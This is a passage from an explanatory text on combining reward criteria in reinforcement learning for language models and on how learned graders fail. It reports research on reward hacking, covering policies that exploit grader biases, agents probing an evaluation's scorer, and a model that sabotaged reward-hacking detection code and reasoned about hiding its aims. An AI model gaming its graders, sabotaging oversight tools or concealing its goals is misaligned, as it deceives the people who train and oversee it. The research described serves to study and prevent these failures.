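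If the combined score is the minimum of the criterion scores, a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another. Only raising the lowest score increases the combined score, so the policy gets no credit for making A more helpful. Using the minimum also makes sense only if 0.5 for accuracy is as good as 0.5 for helpfulness.

A gate treats one criterion as a requirement, as when a grader counts speed only for correct programs. The result depends on which criterion is required and where the threshold is set. If accuracy counted only for answers with a helpfulness of at least 0.6, A would score 0.1 and B would score 0.

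If every criterion is either met or not met, the product and the minimum both pass a response only when it meets all the criteria. A policy that meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time then passes on only 35% of its responses. In the project on heart questions, almost no response would have passed under this rule. Graders therefore usually use a weighted sum to combine long lists of criteria.

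### The arithmetic of a rubric

A rubric can include faults to avoid as well as things to do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the faults negative weights and calculate

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the response and 0 otherwise. The score is the weight of the desired criteria met plus the weight of the faults avoided, divided by the total weight.

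Suppose a rubric has three desired criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and one fault with a weight of 4. The weights total 14.

| Response | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first criterion, avoids the fault | 5 + 4 | 0.64 |
| Meets the first two, commits the fault | 5 + 3 | 0.57 |
| Empty | 4 | 0.29 |
| Meets only the third, commits the fault | 2 | 0.14 |

An empty answer scores 0.29 because it commits no fault. GRPO cancels this offset, as it does any constant added to every score, but the offset matters if the developer later applies a nonlinear function to the score or compares average scores between prompts with different rubrics. Even when the offset cancels, the ranking of the responses still matters, because a policy that can meet only the third criterion, and commits the fault in the attempt, scores higher by writing nothing.

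The number of criteria for a quality also affects its weight. A rubric with six criteria for completeness and one for accuracy, all weighted equally, gives completeness six sevenths of the score. Splitting a criterion into three parts that each keep the original weight triples its weight relative to the other criteria.

### Adding up or leaving it to the judge

OpenAI used an early form of this approach to teach models when and how to refuse. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wrote short statements about a response, for example that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total score was a weighted sum of these probabilities plus the output of a reward model for helpfulness. The researchers fitted the weights on example responses so that the total score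 ranked good responses above bad ones. On a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with not refusing harmless requests, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a separate rubric for every prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had language models write rubrics for medical and science questions, guided by reference answers. Each criterion was labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They compared two ways of getting a score. In the explicit version, a judge checked each criterion and a formula added up the results with a fixed weight for each label. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating.

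The implicit version generally did better. Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, the best version achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and of 7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, so the larger gain comes from a test that resembles the training. In the project on heart questions, one overall rating also did slightly better than a sum with fixed weights, but two other formulas based on rubric scores did much better than either.

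A judge that sets the overall score can treat a dangerous error as decisive in one answer and a missing detail as trivial in another, which fixed weights can't do. But nobody knows what trade-off the judge applies, or whether it applies the same one to the next response. With an explicit sum, a developer can trace a surprising score to the criterion that caused it.

### Why the stated weights can mislead

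A criterion's influence on training depends on more than its explicit weight. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a judge rates style from 0 to 10. The developer cares most about correctness, so they weight it 0.7 and style 0.3.

| Response | Correct | Style | Weighted total | Advantage, normalizing the total | Advantage, normalizing each score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
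| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | −1.41 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.2 | +0.13 | +0.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 2.1 | −0.13 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 2.7 | +1.41 | −0.30 |

With GRPO's usual formula, training most strongly reinforces response 4, which is wrong, and most strongly discourages response 1, which is correct. Even after weighting, the style ratings vary more than the correctness scores (standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.35), so style accounts for most of the advantage.

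*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage.

They also trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward came from BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other from a formula for Japanese readability. The readability scores varied more than the BLEURT scores. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. The last column gives a separate judge's preference between each trained model and the starting model.

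| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO (no division) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Each reward normalized first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In one example, the model trained with GRPO stopped writing Japanese and returned simplified English instead, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation didn't solve the problem, because the reward with the larger spread still dominates the sum. Normalizing each reward reduced the faulty formula's influence but didn't fix the formula itself.

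A simpler remedy is to put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing the style ratings in the example by 10 gives both correct responses a positive advantage. But scores with the same range can still vary by very different amounts, which change from group to group. If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, correctness doesn't vary, and the other criteria determine the whole advantage. If only one of them varies, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight, as it did with the tiny penalty per step. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this for a secondary reward given to agents at every step. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range produced no trend in the size of the normalized rewards, and training collapsed each time.

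Even when a sum of scores ranks responses correctly, a model trained on it can learn the wrong thing for a while. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write programs using a sum of seven scores. A program that passed all the tests earned at least 1.0, while one that failed could earn at most 0.70, including up to 0.30 for resembling the reference solution. But the smallest model solved fewer than 2% of the test problems before training, so most of its groups probably contained no correct program. From such groups, the model learns mainly to avoid crashes and imitate the structure of the reference.

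### Normalizing each criterion first

The last column of the table with the style ratings shows the proposed remedy. For each criterion separately, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, and only then applies the weights:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}.$$

Both correct responses now have positive advantages. Ichihara and colleagues proposed this method without weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, added a final normalization over the whole batch so that using more criteria doesn't make the updates larger.

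Liu and colleagues tested the method on calls to external tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted responses, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its responses had the right format, possibly because the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. *Two is better than one* (2026) supports GDPO with a separate test on a model of the same size, in which one reward measured the model's own certainty. Accuracy stayed near its peak when the algorithm normalized each reward before adding them, but peaked early and then declined when it added the rewards first.

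Other comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. In Hu and colleagues' programming experiments, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other at three of four model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the fourth. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
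|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Weighted sum, then GRPO | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Each reward normalized, no batch step | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% |

GDPO left both models less accurate than before training, although nearly all their responses kept to the length limit. The problem seems to lie in the batch step, or in how Jiang and colleagues implemented it, because normalizing each reward without that step worked about as well as a plain sum. Liu and colleagues, however, found that training sometimes failed without the batch step. Because these results conflict, and Jiang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, a developer should try GDPO with and without the batch step before relying on either version.

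The method DVAO multiplies each normalized reward by its standard deviation again and divides by the weighted sum of the standard deviations. This undoes the normalization and leaves the ordinary weighted sum minus its mean, with a different divisor. CorrGRPO also keeps that sum and changes only the divisor, which it bases on the correlations between the rewards. Both methods change how strongly a whole group affects training, but not the relative sizes of the advantages within it. In the style example, both would still push hardest towards the wrong response 4. CorrGRPO had the highest average accuracy at all four model sizes, exceeding GDPO's by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Its divisor doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so part of the gain may come from no longer dividing by their standard deviation. The programming comparison included no run that tested this.

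One drawback of normalizing each criterion is that it changes what the weights mean. In the style example, the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 made a correct answer worth 2.3 points of style. After normalization, a correct answer is worth about 10.4 points in that group, and if the style ratings had varied a tenth as much, it would be worth only about 1. If a developer sets the weights to real prices, such as the cost of a second of computing time, the criteria no longer trade off at those prices after normalization. The division also magnifies noise in a criterion on which the responses hardly differ.

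A criterion that the policy has almost mastered keeps its influence too. If three of four responses have the right format, the fourth gets a normalized format score of −1.73, even when 95% of the whole batch is formatted correctly. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies each weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the batch's average score on the criterion as a share of its possible range. With $\gamma$ equal to 1, a criterion at 95% keeps 5% of its weight and one at 40% keeps 60%. In the paper's mathematics experiments, correctness was higher than with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on a single training run. The rule assumes that a low average means room for improvement. If a judge never gives more than 6 out of 10, the criterion keeps a large weight even after the policy can no longer improve on it.

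*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects to combining rewards, even normalized ones, because normalization is still a way of weighting them, and conflicting criteria still train the same policy toward different behaviors. Normalization also can't determine which criterion should take priority in a conflict.

### Lower weights or a gate

If one criterion is easy to satisfy and another is hard, a developer may try to protect the hard one by giving the easy one less weight. Liu and colleagues compared this with a gate. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The policy quickly learned to write short responses, but at first its answers became less accurate. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

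They then gave the length reward only to correct answers and kept its weight at 1. AIME is a set of competition problems, and MATH is an easier benchmark.

| Training | AIME: correct | Too long | MATH: correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
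| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

With the gate, both methods solved more AIME problems but exceeded the length limit more often, so some of the gain comes from longer reasoning. The gate had little effect on accuracy on MATH. It also made the effect of the weights more predictable, as lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long responses.

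As with running time, gating on correctness keeps answers that fail quickly from earning credit, but the policy then learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. Verma (2026) also favours this gate in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, and lists normalizing each reward as an idea that failed. Both conclusions are based on one person's runs.

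### Making weak scores count for more

Between a sum, which ignores how low a score is, and a gate, which rejects everything below a threshold, a developer can choose a curve. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow one from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person than to someone with a full larder. They transform a score $r$ before adding it to the others:

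$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau, \\[2mm] \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ marks a satisfactory score, $\beta$ sets the penalty for each point below it, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly gains above it lose value. At $\gamma = 1$, the formula for scores above $\tau$ becomes $\ln(r-\tau+1)$.

The best settings in their search were $\tau = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. With these settings, raising a score from −1 to 0 adds 2 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.22. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both. Each response's raw scores sum to 2. If the grader transforms only the harmlessness score, as the team did, the totals become 1 and about 1.69, so the second response ranks higher.

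In one experiment, Gemma 2B was trained on transformed rewards from two reward models, and a larger model compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, the model trained on transformed rewards won about 34% of comparisons, lost 11% and tied 55%, so it won 75% of those with a winner. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons with a winner.

To separate the two parts of the curve, the team removed one at a time. The table counts a tie as half a win.

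| Curve for harmlessness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper below the threshold, flatter above | 61% | 52% |
| Flatter above only | 57% | 27% |
| Steeper below only | 57% | 59% |

Most of the benefit came from the extra penalty for low scores. Flattening alone produced a model that avoided answering, which is surprising because flattening reduces the reward for being very harmless. The average of the two columns was slightly higher with the penalty alone than with both changes, so a developer could start with just the penalty.

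The threshold is harder to choose than these results suggest. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a single threshold for all prompts, although a reward model's scores aren't comparable between prompts. The log-sigmoid rewards in the previous section avoid this problem because they subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

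## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a learned grader?

A learned grader makes mistakes, and the policy learns from the wrong scores just as it does from the correct ones. The grader can accept a bad response (a *false pass*) or reject a good one (a *false fail*). The number of these errors often matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause them.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, calls an error random if it is equally likely for all responses of the same true quality, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false pass becomes exploitable when the policy produces that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

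### Random errors and repeatable errors

Suppose a policy answers half its questions correctly. A noisy grader passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, at random. Correct answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader, so the average update points in the same direction but is 30% smaller.

Now suppose a different grader is always right, except that it passes every response that contains the sentence "I have checked this result." The policy writes that sentence in 2% of its responses, whether or not they are correct. This grader passes only 2% of wrong answers, so it looks far more accurate than the noisy one. But responses with the sentence always earn 1, while the others earn 0.5 on average, so training makes the sentence more common. Once every response contains it, every response earns 1 and the policy learns nothing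 more, even if many of its answers are still wrong. The false-pass rate has risen from 2% to 100%, although the grader hasn't changed.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do under GRPO. If $\rho_-$ is the rate of false fails and $\rho_+$ the rate of false passes, correct responses earn $1-\rho_-$ on average and wrong ones earn $\rho_+$. The difference is

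$$J = 1 - \rho_- - \rho_+.$$

When $J$ is positive, training reduces the share of wrong responses towards zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. When $J$ is zero, training does not push the share in either direction, and when $J$ is negative, training increases it. The theory treats each prompt separately and assumes that the policy sometimes answers correctly. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs, the effect of training also reversed at $J = 0$.

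Late in training, random false fails slow learning more than random false passes do. When almost every response is correct, a grader has few chances to make a false pass, but it can still fail good responses. In the theory, cutting the share of wrong responses to a tenth of its current level takes about ten times as much total training as has been done so far if the grader makes false fails, and about three times as much if it makes only false passes.

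### How much noise training tolerates

Researchers usually study reward noise on tasks that a program can check, and corrupt the results on purpose so that they know which rewards are wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each. For each group of responses, they reversed all the test results with a chosen probability. Without noise, the model scored 0.890 on validation problems. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that score with up to 20% noise, lost 2 points at 30%, and did much worse at 40% and above. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

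Reversing a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one, so at 30% noise it keeps the correct sign and 40% of its size. Errors that affected responses separately did more harm. At 10% noise, the final score was 0.883 when whole groups flipped and 0.852 when each test result could flip independently, although the lower figure comes from only two runs.

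*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the idea that training tolerates noise. An earlier project had trained a model on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong, and reported accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark within 5% of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were right. They removed these and trained Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9% lower than with correct answers, and no better than when it was rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

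In a sample of 600 training questions from BIRD, a collection of database questions, 372 had human errors that needed correcting. Models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

These results are consistent because they involve different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a prompt came up, so a prompt with reversed rewards on one pass usually had correct ones on the next. They note that this doesn't model persistent blind spots. A wrong reference answer, by contrast, rewards the same mistake every time. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the wrong answers also came from the model being trained, so many were mistakes it already tended to make. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the correct ones.

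A correction that assumes random errors therefore has limited use. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) subtracts the false-pass rate from each reward and divides by $J$, which restores the right average reward if the errors are random. With 10% false passes and 20% false fails added at random, the correction brought results close to those with clean rewards. Zhu and Kang tested a second correction from the same project on data where half the reference answers were wrong, and it did no better than plain GRPO.

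Judges make both kinds of error. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a judge that predicted the tests' results, the best validation score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when they ran the tests. They did only one training run with each judge, and the judges differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made.

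### What systematic errors do

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added known errors to a perfect grader. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and tracked the share of answers that were actually correct.

| Error added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false fails | Slower progress, similar final level |
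| False fail for correct answers in a common formula notation | Slower progress, similar final level |
| False pass for answers close to the correct number | Progress stops early |
| False pass for responses with the word "Certainly" | Progress stops early |
| False pass for responses with the word "python" | Falls to almost zero |

The false fails did little lasting damage because the policy could drop the notation and then receive correct rewards. Accuracy recovers in such a case, but the policy stops using the rejected style, even if users would have preferred it.

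When a grader wrongly passes a type of error, the policy learns to produce that error. When the grader accepted near misses, its false-pass rate was close to 100% by about step 50, and almost every response then earned the same reward. The two keywords had different effects because they changed the policy's method to different degrees. With "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and did the sum much as before. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output, so training reinforced a method that gives wrong answers.

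You can't tell from a grader's error rate before training which of these outcomes to expect. In one comparison, accuracy collapsed when the model was trained with a grader whose false passes were spread unevenly around the correct answer. With a grader whose false passes were spread symmetrically, accuracy only stopped improving early, even though that grader made strictly more errors.

Real graders also consistently miss some faults. Judges have passed responses that were empty or contained little more than a stock opening phrase. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies persistent false passes in unit testing, where the tests miss the same bug every time they run.

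### Reward-model overoptimization

Reward models give continuous scores, so the policy can exploit many small errors at once. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

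The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The change in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\mathrm{best}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

the first for PPO and the second for choosing the best of several responses. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement at the start, and a larger $\beta$ means that errors overtake the improvement sooner. With PPO, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. For best-of-several selection, it is back at twice the distance of the peak.

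Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't raise the gold score at a given KL distance. The set-up was cleaner than real training, though, because the gold model's labels lacked the inconsistency of human judgements.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. But distance from the starting policy is an incomplete measure of the danger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if extreme overestimates are common enough, a policy can reach any score without improving or moving far from its starting point.

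### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same divergence in training with rubrics. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses but had no influence on training.

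The main measure is the *exploitation rate*. Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k(t)\, J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k(t)}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k(t)$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k(t)$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums run over all the criteria of 300 test prompts. The measure is conservative because all three panel members must reject a criterion.

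| Training judge | Agreement with panel: medicine | Science | Exploitation rate: medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 15–21% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel judged that about two thirds of what the policy had newly learned to get credit for was missing from its responses. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also rose, starting near 39% and increasing by about 25 percentage points. With the strong judge, the share showed no upward trend but stayed well above zero.

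The rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting more errors. As real progress slows, fewer new credits are deserved, so the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. The scores are clearer evidence of exploitation. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's score was still at or near its highest point when training ended.

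The same decline appeared on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By these scores it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. One criterion in the rubrics requires a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The kinds of error would look like this:

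| Error | Share | What the judge might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is enough | 36.0% | The rise in plasma volume, with nothing about dilution |
| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | A remark from which a reader could infer the dilution |
| A related point counts as the required one | 29.4% | A general passage about blood in pregnancy |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The team concludes that the errors reflect a general difficulty in applying rubrics. However, other language models described and classified the errors, so some of the similarity could come from how those models did this.

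The panel is a better grader than the weak judge, but it is still imperfect. Against the verdicts of medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81, where 100 is full agreement. The strong judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A gap of four to six points on a fixed set of responses accompanied a very large difference in training, though each of the four set-ups had only one training run.

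### A warning signal without a panel

Asking three frontier models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses, and calculated how probable the policy made those responses with and without the rubric. If $\ell$ is the mean log-probability per token and $C$ the rubric, the signal is the average of

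$$\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C).$$

It is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same thing without the rubric as it would with it. This is a useful target because the policy did far better when it could see the rubric. Even before training, the policy with the rubric scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine, about twice the score of any later version without it.

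The signal followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, it peaked in the middle of training, near the panel's own peak. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the signal's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training score was highest. But the signal measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect faults in the rubric.

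### When the rubric favours a worse response

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward the wrong thing. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of responses twice, once with the rubric and once without it. A majority vote gave a winner both times on 432 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 373 of these (86%) when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 355 (82%) when it didn't.

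Without the rubric, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain the difference. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The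 team didn't train on a rubric with a different balance, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Judges without a rubric can penalize a fault that nobody thought to list, but the instructions for these judges favoured short answers. The judges had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. They rated factual correctness by the number of errors, with the lowest rating for five or more, so a long response scored worse than a short one with the same proportion of false claims. In a separate analysis, responses that met more content criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them.

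Extra false claims in medical advice are harmful even if the proportion of claims that are false stays the same, so the lower correctness rating is a warning. The lower overall rating is harder to interpret, because experts had checked how well the panel applied single criteria but not whether its overall preferences matched theirs. The gap was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41 and judges without a rubric preferred the starting model on 57% of the prompts that had a winner. A blind comparison of the two models' responses by physicians would give better evidence than either kind of judge.

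### Biases that the policy discovers

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of a response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a known bias. One judge scored each response with a rubric, and another added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. For each feature, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct (instruction following).

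The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the rewarded feature may have been too rare in early responses. The table gives an odds ratio for each of the six runs, measured over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
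| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features that were rarer in good responses took longer to spread. As training makes good responses more likely, it also makes the features that often accompany them more likely, so the policy soon produces those features often enough to learn about the grader's bonus. A bias towards something usually harmless, such as thoroughness, is therefore more dangerous early in training than a bias towards something plainly bad. The evidence is six runs of one small model, with a bonus much cruder than most real biases.

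On HealthBench, the policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, while the one that learned self-praise scored 36.1, below the starting model's 42.8. Arena-Hard, another benchmark scored by a judge, did not reliably show the damage. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus, perhaps because the Arena-Hard judge favors similar responses to the training grader. Monitors that read training steps one at a time missed three of the six cases, while an agent that compared early and late responses found all six.

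### Rubrics written by models

Developers often have a language model write the rubrics, and the model can introduce errors before any judge applies them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents reported no trials of prevention. A generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36.

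The team had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such questions. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer intended to get the highest score. A rubric counted as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as the honest one and made a claim that the evidence didn't support. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 especially difficult questions, rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims were never exploited. Asking the models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rate on these questions, but it was still between 22% and 49% for the three models tested.

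The rates depend heavily on which model checks whether a claim goes beyond the evidence. For the same 45 rubrics and answers, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacking model could also read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't. The results show that the faults exist, but not how often a policy would find them during reinforcement learning.

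### Effects on other behaviour

Exploiting a grader may also change what a model does on tasks the grader never scores. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A training experiment from Anthropic provides more direct evidence on whether exploiting a grader causes such changes.

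In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. One trick was to end the program with a success code before any test could fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production runs, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, its behaviour on other tests got worse.

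When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. It reasoned about hiding its real aims in half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were. After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the misbehaviour spread mainly because the model associated cheating with bad conduct, rather than because of the cheating itself.

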